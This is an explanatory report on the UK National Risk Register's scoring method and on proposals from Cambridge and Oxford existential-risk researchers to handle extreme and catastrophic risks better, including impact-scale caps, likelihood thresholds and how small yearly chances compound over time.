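# Think-Tank and Academic Proposals for Putting Extreme Risks on National Risk Registers

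## How national risk registers work and what the reformers mean by extreme risk

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it thinks serious enough to plan for nationally. Floods, pandemics, power failures and terrorist attacks are typical entries, and each comes with an estimate of how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Many countries publish a register or carry out a similar assessment, according to the Business Continuity Institute's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026).

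The UK has a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which circulates inside government and among local emergency planners, and a public version, the National Risk Register (NRR). The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other government departments, first published the NRR in 2008. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It is written for professionals in business, the voluntary sector and emergency planning, while households get separate advice on a government website. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government counts 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, 95 in all. The Cabinet Office stressed in its press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), that the register is a planning tool, not a prediction.

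Since 2020 a fairly small group of researchers in Cambridge, Oxford and London has argued that this system handles the rarest and worst events badly, including those that could kill millions. Most of their proposals concern a specific step in the assessment.

### How the UK makes its assessment

Each risk on the register is assigned to a lead government department. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report that the Cabinet Office published on the same day as the register, says that the ministry that deals with a sector from day to day also identifies and assesses the serious risks in it and makes sure that plans exist. The energy department, for example, leads on a national power outage. To be included in the register, a risk has to meet a minimum level of likelihood or impact, called the inclusion threshold.

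The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event after the department has set aside highly unlikely variants. In internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office told departments to make the scenario "challenging yet plausible" and detailed enough for planners to work out the consequences. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, called the scenario a subjective judgement that falls somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Much of the later argument is about this step, because the variants that a department sets aside as too unlikely are often the ones the reformers worry about.

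Departments then give each scenario two scores, each from 1 to 5. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within the assessment horizon. The horizon is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because malicious threats change faster. Until 2022 it was two years for all risks. For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate likelihood from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the targets, then convert the result into a percentage so that attacks can be plotted on the same chart as accidents and natural hazards.

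The impact score combines seven separate scores, for human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. Departments count mainly the harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition, has the scales:

| Score | Chance within the horizon | Deaths | Economic cost |
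|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The bands for likelihood and deaths both rise about fivefold at each step, but the deaths scale stops at 5, which covers anything above 1,000 deaths. If the fivefold steps continued, 140,000 deaths would score 8 and ten million would score 10.

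Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the risks for weak evidence and inconsistent scores. Their members come from government, industry, charities and universities. When the House of Lords committee described the process in 2021, it ran on a two-year cycle, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and ministers gave the final approval. The government has since moved to what it calls a dynamic process, in which departments reassess a risk whenever the evidence changes. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first public edition to follow it. Under this process, the government raised the impact score for a failure of the water supply to 5 in the 2026 edition, after further analysis showed that such a failure would hurt essential services much more than officials had expected.

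The scores are meant to guide planning. The government undertakes to plan, through the lead departments, for every risk in the NSRA. In England, 38 local partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies use the assessment to write registers for their own areas. Central oversight was weak in 2021 because the Cabinet Office, as the House of Lords committee found, had no formal power to audit departments' plans. The Cabinet Office now co-leads each "whole-system" risk, meaning one that would involve most of the government at once, though the lead departments keep their role. In *Are we ready?* (November 2026), a newer Lords committee called current resilience plans largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time, not several that coincide or set each other off.

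The government plans for a representative range of risks rather than trying to list every one. It prepares for the consequences those risks share, such as mass casualties or loss of power, so that the same stockpiles and response teams can be used whatever the cause. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a particular hazard has no entry of its own, but a weaker one if that hazard would be a thousand times larger than anything on the list, because capacity built for the listed scenarios may be far too small.

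The register is also limited to acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response. The government assesses chronic risks, which weaken security, the economy or ways of life over years, in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis with its own method. These include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence. Departments must still show how chronic risks contribute to acute ones when they update an entry.

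### Covid-19 and the people who took up the question

Before 2020, other countries thought well of the British system. After Covid-19 arrived, critics pointed to the 2017 register, in which the government had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the 2021 Lords committee, said in a statement carried by WiredGov that the government had been advised of up to 100 deaths, but more than 140,000 people had died by December 2021.

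The comparison is slightly unfair. UK officials had not overlooked pandemics, which had been in the top tier of national security risks for a decade, but they planned for influenza. The UK government later explained that they had assumed a flu plan would largely work for any other disease that spreads through the air. The low figure came from a separate entry for new diseases other than flu. The failure was in that entry's scenario, because the officials who wrote it did not imagine a new disease on the scale of a flu pandemic. For people already worried about much worse events, this was probably as good an opportunity to make their case as they would get.

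Three organisations made the most use of it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, studies threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. In November 2020 it published Hilton and Baylon's *Risk management in the UK* (2020), which drew on interviews with current and former civil servants and was the first of the reform packages. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, had similar interests but took a more philosophical approach; it closed in 2024. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a Whitehall think tank that turns this kind of research into proposals officials can act on. It cites as inspirations the academic study of existential risk and some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the problems where effort does the most good.

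The three organisations have people in common. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, wrote CLTR's best-known report with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran CLTR and were also affiliated with CSER. Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote CSER's *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, later led CLTR's work on AI. Sam Hilton, a CSER research affiliate, wrote the 2020 paper while also working for Lord Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER. Rees then sat on the Lords committee that took evidence from most of these people.

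None of this is improper, and close ties are normal in a small field, but they affect how to count support for an idea. When several documents in this debate propose the same reform, the proposals often come from the same few people. For example, Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, recommended that government adopt the private sector's post of Chief Risk Officer and its "three lines of defence" model, which separates the people who own risks from those who oversee them and those who audit both. *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021), which appeared on FHI's website, makes the same two proposals.

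### What counts as extreme

The Lords committee began its call for evidence by asking what witnesses understood by "extreme risk". It reported that they did not agree on an answer.

Existential risk and global catastrophic risk are narrower terms than extreme risk and easier to define. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord told the committee in *Written evidence (RSK0033)* that such a catastrophe differs from other disasters because the UK could not, by definition, recover from even one. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life across the world. Authors often set the threshold at a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today, but some use lower thresholds of around 10 million deaths. An existential catastrophe that kills people on that scale is also a global catastrophe, but most global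 catastrophes would leave enough survivors to rebuild.

"Extreme risk" is the looser term that reformers tend to use with governments, and their thresholds for it differ by orders of magnitude. Hilton set the threshold at thousands of deaths, and CSER's researchers set it at millions. CLTR gives no number and refers to "high impact threats with global reach". The Lords committee's definition is broader still, covering high-impact events that would damage many aspects of society and hinder the government's strategic objectives. Such a risk can be regional, and it need not kill anyone if the loss of value or the harm to society is large enough.

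By Hilton's threshold, the register has long contained extreme risks, because any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths already gets the top score. The complaint then has to be that the government assesses those risks badly. Many entries in the top row fall short of CSER's threshold, and the complaint there is more that the register has no proper place for a whole class of event. A minister could truthfully say that the register covers extreme risks in Hilton's sense without answering this second complaint.

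The register's scoring suits the largest risks poorly. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. This is a personal judgement, and many people would put the chance far lower. Spread evenly over the century, his estimate comes to about 0.9% in any five years. On the register's scales, that is a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5 for all existential risks put together. A single risk would need roughly a 4% chance of happening this century to get out of the bottom likelihood band. An official who accepted all of Ord's numbers and applied the method correctly would still place human extinction on the unlikely side of the chart, with the same impact score as an accident that kills 1,500 people. This is why reformers are interested in longer horizons, and in vulnerability assessments, which measure how badly prepared a country is for something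 instead of how likely it is.

### Judging what governments did

Government responses to the researchers' requests fall into four grades. A request was *adopted* if the government did substantially what the researchers asked, and *adopted in altered form* if it did something recognisably similar but weaker, narrower or by another route. It was *considered but not adopted* if ministers or officials examined it and then declined it or let it drop, and *not taken up* if there is no public sign that anyone in government engaged with it.

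The last grade is the least certain in the British case, because the main assessment, the NSRA, is secret. The UK government acknowledges that it leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the public register, the NRR, and it merges others into groups with an average score. A risk that is missing from the NRR may therefore still be in the NSRA.

A grade of "adopted" does not show that the researchers caused the change. For example, the House of Lords committee criticised the NSRA's method in December 2021, but ministers had already promised to review it in March. Hilton and Baylon's paper came before that promise, but so did the pandemic, which gave the Cabinet Office good reason to review its methods regardless of the paper. The committee's criticism may not have come from the researchers either, since many of the 99 written submissions it received were from people with no connection to existential-risk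 research. Better evidence of influence would be an official document that credits the proposal, or an account from someone who was present when officials made the decision.

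## Hilton and Baylon's critique of the UK risk assessment method

The most technical of the reform proposals exists in three versions. In July 2020 Sam Hilton, Toby Ord and Haydn Belfield, a project manager at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), submitted CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Written Evidence (C190076)* to the House of Commons. Hilton and Caroline Baylon reworked it that November as *Risk management in the UK*, and in February 2021 Hilton updated the argument for the Lords committee. The proposal draws on about a dozen interviews with civil servants, most of them held before Covid-19, and on a comparison with how companies manage risk. Hilton had worked on nuclear safety and financial stability as a civil servant, and both subjects appear in the examples.

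Hilton and Baylon softened their tone between July and November, though their list of faults hardly changed. In July they called the UK's risk assessment process unfit for purpose, but by November they were asking readers to treat its faults as opportunities for improvement. They maintained throughout that the UK assessed risk better than most countries.

A dozen interviews is thin evidence about a classified process, and Hilton and Baylon relied partly on a leaked copy of the 2019 assessment. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later released the official guidance for that assessment, which confirms their main factual claims about the rules and includes one rule worse than anything Hilton described.

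### Risks that never reached the assessment

Under the guidance, a risk qualified only if it could credibly happen in the next two years. An earlier edition of the public register, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), covered the next five years. According to Hilton, officials shortened this period in 2019 and removed much of the longer-term thinking at the same time.

Extending the horizon from two years to five barely changes the ranking of hazards with a small, steady yearly chance, such as earthquakes, because it multiplies all their probabilities by about the same factor. The horizon matters more for hazards that are growing. If a new technology has no chance of causing a disaster for three years and a 2% chance in each year after that, the risk is zero over two years, about 4% over five and about 13% over ten. Hilton gives the example of disinformation, which the government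 added to the public register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G infrastructure.

The interviews suggest that officials shortened the horizon partly because ministers had not used the long-term information that researchers collected for them, which left civil servants little reason to go on producing it. If so, lengthening the horizon would not by itself make ministers pay attention.

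The next public register, published soon after the paper, plotted the chance of each scenario happening within a single year. Resilience First (2021) remarked that this did not address the complaint about emerging risks. The government has since returned to a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, which is still short for the risks that concern CSER. When asked how the register dealt with climate tipping points, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2025) replied in *Climate Change* that it covers acute risks likely to occur over the next two to five years, and that officials consider how longer-term trends affect those risks.

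The guidance also set a numerical threshold for accidents and natural hazards. There had to be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. Officials put anything less likely on a list of "risks under review", to be reconsidered later.

Hilton objects partly because the threshold doesn't account for the scale of the harm. It would exclude an event with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing ten million people in Britain, even though that averages 50 deaths a year. It would include an accident with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 100 people, which averages one death a year. Hilton's own example is a supervolcano that stops food production worldwide, roughly a 1-in-100,000-year event. Some researchers think countries could prepare for it cheaply by stockpiling mushroom spores and bacteria that feed on wood.

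Hilton and Baylon also argue that nobody can estimate likelihoods this small for many of the risks in question. If something has not happened in *n* years of records, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that its yearly chance is below about 3/*n*. To show from the record alone that a hazard's yearly chance is under 1 in 100,000, officials would need about 300,000 years of observations, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Geologists can supply something like that for volcanoes, but a new technology has no such record. The assessor has to guess, and whether the government considers the risk at all depends on that guess.

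Hilton also argues, less convincingly, that the national threshold is lax compared with the nuclear safety standard. The Health and Safety Executive asked nuclear power stations to keep the risk of death to any one member of the public below 1 in 100,000 a year. But an event with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone in the country exposes each person to about the risk that the nuclear limit allows. The two standards conflict only if it is worse for everyone to die at once than for the same number to die separately. Existential-risk researchers believe this, but the claim needs a separate argument.

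Hilton did not describe the guidance's rule that a risk can be left out if "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it". This rule probably matters more than the probability threshold. Ord's estimate of one in six for the century comes to about 1 in 550 a year for all existential risks together, nearly two hundred times the threshold. An official could still have left them all out on the ground that the evidence behind such figures is too weak to score.

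Hilton also wrote as if the threshold applied to every risk, but attacks had a separate test. A department had to show credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability, which were also used to score an attack's likelihood. Officials therefore did not have to estimate the frequency of terrorism before including it. The test was less useful for an engineered pathogen that nobody can make yet, because it covered only the next two years and would exclude a capability five years away.

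### Recent events and manageable worst cases

Departments estimate many likelihoods from similar past events, which is sensible for storms and floods. Hilton objects that they look mostly at the recent past. Officials added volcanic ash only after the Icelandic eruptions of 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the 1700s, including the Laki eruption of 1783–84, was already available. HM Government's *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register January 2011 Edition* (2011) confirms that volcanic hazards were new since the 2010 edition.

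Severe space weather was also new, which counts slightly in the government's favour. It took the 2010 eruption to make officials review natural hazards more widely, but they then identified one that had not just occurred.

Officials seem to have looked less far back when assessing disease. Hilton and Baylon infer from old registers that officials based their pandemic estimates on the 1918 influenza, SARS in 2002 and Ebola in 2013, and ignored the plague and the cholera pandemics of the 1800s. The civil servants they interviewed thought the 2017 figure of up to 100 deaths from a new disease was justifiable on the evidence at the time. Hilton disagrees, and points to a 2016 World Economic Forum report in which a SARS-like disease might kill tens of millions.

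Even a long record can mislead about the very largest events. Hilton cites a 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom on this effect, which they call the anthropic shadow. Anyone alive to study the past must live in a world where nothing has wiped out humanity, so the record will look reassuring even if the true risk is high.

Hilton overstates the case by blaming the Covid-19 failure on all of these gaps together. New infectious diseases already had an entry, so neither the horizon nor the threshold had kept them out. But the reliance on SARS and Ebola helps explain why that entry's scenario was so small.

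The best evidence on how officials chose the size of a scenario is a remark by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson to a Commons committee in 2011. He recalled that the real worst case for influenza was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those who caught it. Officials felt that this was "almost unpreparable for". They used the 1918 pandemic instead, because the NHS could plan for something of that size at a reasonable cost.

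The gap between these two scenarios is very large. In an older national assessment that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, up to half the population falls ill with influenza and up to 750,000 people die, a fatality rate of about 2.5%. At a rate of 60%, the same number of infections would kill about 18 million people. That figure is an illustration, since a disease that deadly might well spread less, but it gives an idea of how much harm an assessment can leave out by considering only "reasonable" worst cases.

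Planners need a scenario they can act on, and a hospital manager can do very little with one in which 18 million people die. But the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Future of Humanity Institute researchers objected that the government also uses this scenario to measure the risk and compare it with others. The score therefore mixes how bad an event could be with how much the state thinks it can handle, and a disaster could get a lower score because it would overwhelm the country.

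A single scenario also tends to produce a single plan. The influenza strategy contained nothing on lockdowns beyond isolating the ill and possibly closing schools. Hilton contrasts it with the Thames Estuary 2100 flood plan, which its authors designed to be adjusted as sea levels rise. The Commons submission proposed three disease scenarios in place of the existing ones:

- a disease that nobody can contain but that kills a low share of those infected, as in 1918, and that need not be influenza
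- a deadlier disease that can still be contained, such as SARS or Ebola
- a disease that is both uncontained and highly lethal, like the Black Death

As far as the authors could tell, the government had not prepared for the last of these.

### The scale that stops at 5

In evidence to the Lords, Hilton shows why the cap on the impact scale matters by extending the scale past 5. In the table below, each further level multiplies deaths by five and cost by ten.

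| Level | Deaths in the UK | Economic cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | £10–100 billion | |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | £100 billion–£1 trillion | |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 | £1–10 trillion | 2008 financial crisis (over £1 trillion) |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 | over £10 trillion | Covid-19 by December 2021 (over 140,000 deaths) |
| 9 | 625,001–3.1 million | | older influenza scenario (750,000 deaths) |
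| 10 | 3.1–15.6 million | | |
| 11 | 15.6–78 million | | bird flu at 60% fatality (18 million deaths) |

Hilton put Covid-19 at "7 or 8" because in February 2021 the death toll had only recently passed 100,000. Both events happened within two decades, so the missing levels are not just for remote possibilities. The Commons submission understated the problem. A footnote equated level 5 with about 1% mortality, or more than 600,000 deaths. On the bands that the government published later that year, level 5 begins just above 1,000 deaths, or about 0.0015% of the population.

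Adding more levels would be somewhat complicated because the scales for deaths and cost grow at different rates. At the top of level 1, eight deaths count the same as £10 million, or £1.25 million per death, while at the top of level 4, 1,000 deaths count the same as £10 billion, or £10 million per death. The implied value of a life doubles at each level and would reach £80 million at level 7. The cost scale would also reach its practical limit before the deaths scale, since the top of level 7 would be £10 trillion, several times what the UK produces in a year. Hilton suspected that the scales were not comparable and asked for care in combining logarithmic scores. These figures support that suspicion, at least for deaths and money.

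The harm the cap does depends on how people use the score. Under the 2019 guidance, officials used a risk's place on the chart to judge whether it needed a specific plan or whether generic plans would be enough. A pandemic at level 5 already gets the most serious treatment, and planners can read the number of deaths in the scenario. The cap is harmful when a minister has to compare risks within the top row, because the chart gives no reason to spend more on an event that kills 800,000 people than on one that kills 1,500.

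Hilton's comparison of the 2020 register with Treasury estimates needs caution. The register's financial crisis appeared to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than the Treasury estimated. The Treasury put the chance at 4.5% and the cost at about £1.2 trillion, so the register's crisis would cost around £120 million, which is absurdly low. But HM Government's *National Risk Register 2020 edition* (2020) warns readers not to treat the cost and death bands as criteria for a risk's overall position, because that position combines several kinds of harm. If Hilton worked out the cost from the position on the chart, the factor of 10,000 may be far too high.

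### The remedies

Hilton took two of the main remedies from companies. The more radical is the vulnerability assessment, in which a firm ranks risks by their size and its own lack of preparation, so it does not have to guess at tiny probabilities. The method also removes the argument over time horizons, because a gap in preparation exists now, regardless of when the disaster comes.

A vulnerability score does not distinguish a common danger from a fanciful one. Suppose two hazards could each kill 100,000 people and the country has no plan for either. One has a 1 in 50 chance each year and the other 1 in 500,000. They would get the same vulnerability score, but a programme that halves the deaths would save 1,000 lives a year on average in the first case and one life every ten years in the second. A government could also imagine endless disasters for which it is unprepared, and would need some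 judgement of likelihood to decide which to consider.

The July 2020 submission said it was "unclear how appropriate this would be at a national level". Hilton's later evidence omits this doubt and recommends greater use of the method. The doubt was fair, but a good reply is that many rare disasters expose the same weakness. Hilton notes that volcanoes, plant disease, environmental damage and nuclear explosions could each cut the world's food supply by more than 10%. Each may be too unlikely to justify its own plan, but a lack of food reserves matters in all of them, and their probabilities add up. The method therefore seems most useful as a supplement for finding weaknesses that several poorly understood risks share, with rough likelihoods kept wherever there is data. The government already includes vulnerability when it scores attacks, so the idea would not be new to it.

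The other corporate remedy is to write two scenarios for each risk. In the first, nobody does anything to manage the risk, so assessors can see its full size and compare it with others. The second shows the damage that remains after the planned measures, which is the damage the organisation has decided to accept. This addresses the problem Ferguson described. The 60% bird flu would go into the first scenario, and if ministers thought it too expensive to prepare for, the second would show how many deaths they were accepting. A government may dislike the idea partly for that reason. It is also hard to decide what "no management" means for a country that already has hospitals and flood barriers.

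Hilton's last proposal was for officials to follow the Blackett Review's advice and give each risk a numerical probability and a grade for the quality of the evidence. A panel of outside experts wrote the review, a 2012 study of high-impact, low-probability risks, for the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence (republished by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). The grades would let readers distinguish a 1% estimate based on a century of data from one based on a guess. Publishing the probabilities would also let outsiders check them, as they can with the Office for Budget Responsibility's economic forecasts. No single event can refute a 1% estimate, but over several editions outsiders should be able to see whether risks in the 5–25% band happen about that often.

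### What changed in the later registers

This last remedy was adopted more fully than the others, though not as the explicit grade Hilton had asked for. HM Government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023) gives a percentage range for each likelihood score. Assessors also give the scores a confidence rating, which depends partly on the quality of the evidence, and readers see the uncertainty as lines extending from each point on the chart.

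The cap on impact scores remains in the 2023 edition, HM Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) and the 2026 edition, which all score impact from 1 to 5. The bands for deaths are the same in 2023 and 2025 as they were in 2020. They are probably the same in 2026 too, because Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the new edition's "moderate" level as up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches the old level 3. The label for the top cost band has changed from "more than £10 billion" to "tens of billions", which, read literally, excludes a financial crisis as costly as the one in 2008.

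The effect is visible in the current edition. DHSC, the health department, puts the 2025 register's pandemic scenario at 840,000 deaths, which would be level 9 on the extended scale. The UK government plots a pandemic in the same square as a failure of the water supply on the chart in its 2026 guide. One possible improvement is that the guide describes the impact score as driven by the most severe consequences across the seven kinds of harm, whereas earlier editions said only that officials combined the seven scores. If the method itself has changed, a risk that is severe in one respect and mild in the others should no longer have its score averaged down.

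The definition of a worst case is almost word for word what it was in 2020. Departments write more than one scenario for some risks, such as flooding, but the public register has only one pandemic scenario, which the government made more generic after Covid-19. The government did consider the paired scenarios, one from before mitigation and one from after. A document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists them among the questions for a review of the method, but the public registers have no such pairs. DHSC describes the 840,000 deaths as the toll of an unmitigated pandemic, so a scenario from before mitigation does exist for this one risk. None of the three editions ranks accidents or natural hazards by vulnerability.

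The public documents do not show what happened to the 1 in 100,000 threshold. The 2023 and 2025 editions refer to a threshold for inclusion without giving a number. The rule about insufficient evidence was in internal guidance, and no later version of that guidance is public.

Hilton and Baylon had also asked for an independent body to review the whole assessment, as the Paul Scherrer Institute does in Switzerland. In January 2021, two months after their paper, the Cabinet Office commissioned an outside review of the method, which became the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*. This was narrower than their request because it did not cover the assessments themselves. By 2025 ministers had brought in external experts to examine the classified assessments. In the 2023 register the government credits the Academy and the Lords inquiry with informing its new method, and does not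 mention CSER there. Hilton's evidence was one of the 99 submissions to that inquiry, so some of it may have reached the Cabinet Office that way.

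## The Cambridge submissions on a separate category for catastrophic risk

Hilton and Baylon wanted to repair the method that officials use for every risk. Other researchers at CSER argued that the largest risks differ enough from floods and terrorist attacks that the government should treat them as a separate class. They made this case in two submissions in 2021, and four of them worked on both. *Written evidence (RSK0063)* (Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, January 2021) went to the House of Lords committee on risk. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, September 2021) responded to a Cabinet Office consultation on a new national resilience strategy.

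The Cambridge submissions argued that catastrophes on this scale are complex and mostly unprecedented, so the experience that helps officials assess floods is of little use. They also argued that because nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, any useful response has to come beforehand.

Avin and colleagues asked the committee to ensure that any government risk assessment could also handle global catastrophic and existential risks. Maas and colleagues asked the Cabinet Office to define both terms in the strategy's glossary, name such risks in its opening vision, and accept planning for them as part of the government's job. They also made separate requests on disease and AI. Together, these requests come close to a separate category, but neither document contains a draft of one or specifies where it would sit on the register or how officials would score the risks in it.

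### Breaking a catastrophe into three parts

The submissions did offer a way to analyse catastrophic risks, taken from *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, a 2018 paper by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, including Lord Rees. A register normally starts from a hazard, such as an earthquake or a virus. The CSER researchers think this is too simple, because a hazard does great harm only if a society is vulnerable to it. They divide each catastrophe into three parts.

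- The critical system is whatever people need in order to survive in their present numbers and way of life, and the threat pushes it past a safe limit. The researchers arrange these systems in seven levels, from the physical conditions that make the Earth habitable up to institutions and technologies.
- The spread mechanism carries the damage around the world. Wind and ocean currents can do this, and so can transport networks, the internet, and anything that copies itself.
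- The failure to prevent or mitigate is the human part. Individuals, institutions and international bodies can each fail.

When a virus escapes from a laboratory, the critical system at risk is the human body, and the virus has to damage a vital part of it badly enough to kill a large share of the people it infects. The virus spreads by copying itself and travelling with its hosts through airports and other crowded places. Failures occur at several levels: a technician misjudges a danger, the laboratory has too few staff or the wrong incentives, nobody outside monitors the laboratory or enforces the rules, and health authorities then fail to identify and contain the outbreak in time.

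All three parts have to go wrong to produce a global catastrophe. Covid-19 spread everywhere and governments failed to contain it, but it killed a small share of the people it infected. When Avin and colleagues wrote to the Lords, the death toll was just over two million, or 0.025% of the world's population. The lower threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths, about five times that toll, and the higher one is a tenth of the world's population, about 400 times that toll.

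If the same virus had come from farm animals because a government had spent too little on veterinary surveillance, the critical system and the spread mechanism would be the same, and hospitals would need the same preparations. But better laboratory safety would not have prevented it. A scenario that gives only the number of infections and deaths does not show this difference.

The method can also show what different hazards have in common. The 2018 paper sorts eight scenarios by critical system and spread mechanism. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war have very different causes, but each could darken the sky and disrupt the food supply. Ways of producing food without much sunlight would help in all three. This is similar to Hilton's argument about food reserves and to the government's practice of planning for shared consequences. The paper also cautions that a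 policy isn't a priority just because it applies to several risks, since its cost, its effectiveness and the likelihood of each risk still matter.

The classification's main limitation for a national register is that it includes no probabilities and no measure of size. It helps an official break a catastrophe into its components, but not decide which risks count as catastrophic. For that, CSER relies on the death tolls, and its two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. The human failures are also the least developed part of the classification, though a department could do most about them. Avin and colleagues left them out of their table because specifying exactly what went wrong splits each scenario into many narrower ones.

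### The dispute over paragraph 39

The Cabinet Office already had its own categories when Maas and colleagues wrote. In its July 2021 call for evidence, *The National Resilience Strategy*, it described catastrophic risks as very unlikely events with consequences so widespread that they need their own plans. Its examples were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, AI risks, and widespread power cuts. In paragraph 39, it wrote that some "more existential risks", a group that included a large meteor strike, were so improbable that planning for them might "not be practicable". It left monitoring them to outside organisations, and named FHI and the "Centre for Existential Risk", presumably CSER.

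Maas and colleagues called this position untenable for three reasons. One is that a low probability does not settle whether to act. They cite Ord's estimate that the chance of a large asteroid strike over the next century is about one in a million, and point out that the American and European space agencies have planetary defence programmes anyway.

This is true, but the meteor is still the government's best example. A chance of one in a million per century is one in 100 million per year, a thousandth of the threshold officials used for accidents and natural hazards in 2019. Even if the impact killed everyone in Britain, it would average less than one British death a year. If it killed everyone in the world, the average would be about 80 deaths a year. That is a stronger reason for countries to share the cost of a defence, as the submission suggests Britain might, than for Britain to write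 its own plan.

Another reason concerns risks that are likely to cause harm and have a small chance of being catastrophic. Most projections show climate change doing serious damage, and some research estimates a 10% chance of warming above 6°C at high concentrations of greenhouse gases. Work on the likely damage should also make the extreme outcome less likely, so the government does not have to justify that work by the extreme outcome alone.

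The last reason is that many of these risks aren't very unlikely, at least over a lifetime. The submission concedes that the Cabinet Office may be right about something like a supernova, but treats such cases as exceptions.

Part of the disagreement between the Cabinet Office and CSER came from how they classified risks. The Cabinet Office had in effect sorted them by likelihood, calling those worth planning for "catastrophic" and those too remote "existential", while CSER sorts them by severity. Most researchers rank engineered pathogens and AI high among existential risks, yet the Cabinet Office had put biological and AI risks among those that need plans. The remaining disagreement was about how severe a version of those risks the government should plan for, which paragraph 39 doesn't address.

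Maas and colleagues also asked what monitoring the government expected from CSER, and how the government would react if a research centre reported that a risk had suddenly grown. FHI, one of the two named monitors, has since closed.

### How small yearly chances add up

The claim about lifetimes rests on a short piece of arithmetic. If an event has a chance *p* of happening in any one year, the chance that it does not happen that year is 1 − *p*. The chance that it fails to happen for *n* years running is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that it happens at least once is

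1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same every year and that the years are independent. Maas and colleagues apply it to nuclear war, with a yearly chance of 1.17%. Over two years, the register's horizon for attacks, the chance is 2.3%. It rises to 11% over ten years and 59% over 75 years, which is the submission's "nearly 60%" for a child born today.

The yearly probability used in the formula is much less certain than the formula itself. The submission attributes it to models of nuclear war risk, but it comes from an article by the research group Rethink Priorities (2019), in which Luisa Rodriguez combined surveys, forecasts and the historical record. Rodriguez corrected the figure to 1.1% in June 2019, two years before CSER used it, after finding a mistake in one of the forecasts, and warned that the estimates were "deceptively precise". The correction matters less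 than the spread among the estimates, since it lowers the lifetime figure only to 56%. The table below shows the yearly figures that Rethink Priorities collected, and the other figures in it are calculated with the formula.

| Event | Basis | Per year | Over 2 years | Over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | 2005 expert survey, ten-year forecast | 2.21% | 4.4% | 81% |
| Nuclear weapons used in war | one war in 74 years | 1.4% | 2.8% | 65% |
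| Attack by a state that kills at least one person | 2018 forecasts, to 2021 only | 0.40% | 0.8% | 26% |
| War that kills at least a million | 2008 expert survey | 0.39% | 0.8% | 25% |
| War that kills at least a billion | 2008 expert survey | 0.12% | 0.24% | 9% |
| War that causes human extinction | 2008 expert survey | 0.011% | 0.02% | 0.8% |

The estimates don't all describe the same event. Some would include a single bomb that killed one person, which is not a global catastrophe by any definition. Apart from extinction, only the row for a war that kills a billion people clearly meets CSER's higher threshold, and the lifetime chance of such a war is about 9%, not 59%. The ten-year forecast in the top row expired in 2014 without a nuclear attack, which is weak evidence that it was too high. The historical rate in the second row comes from 1945, when only one country had the bomb and nobody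 could retaliate.

Compounding an average yearly rate also overstates the lifetime chance when the true rate is unknown. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.39% or 1.95%. Compounding the average, 1.17%, gives a lifetime chance of 59%, but compounding the two rates separately gives 25% and 77%, which average 51%. The results differ because increases in the yearly rate add less to the lifetime chance as it approaches 100%.

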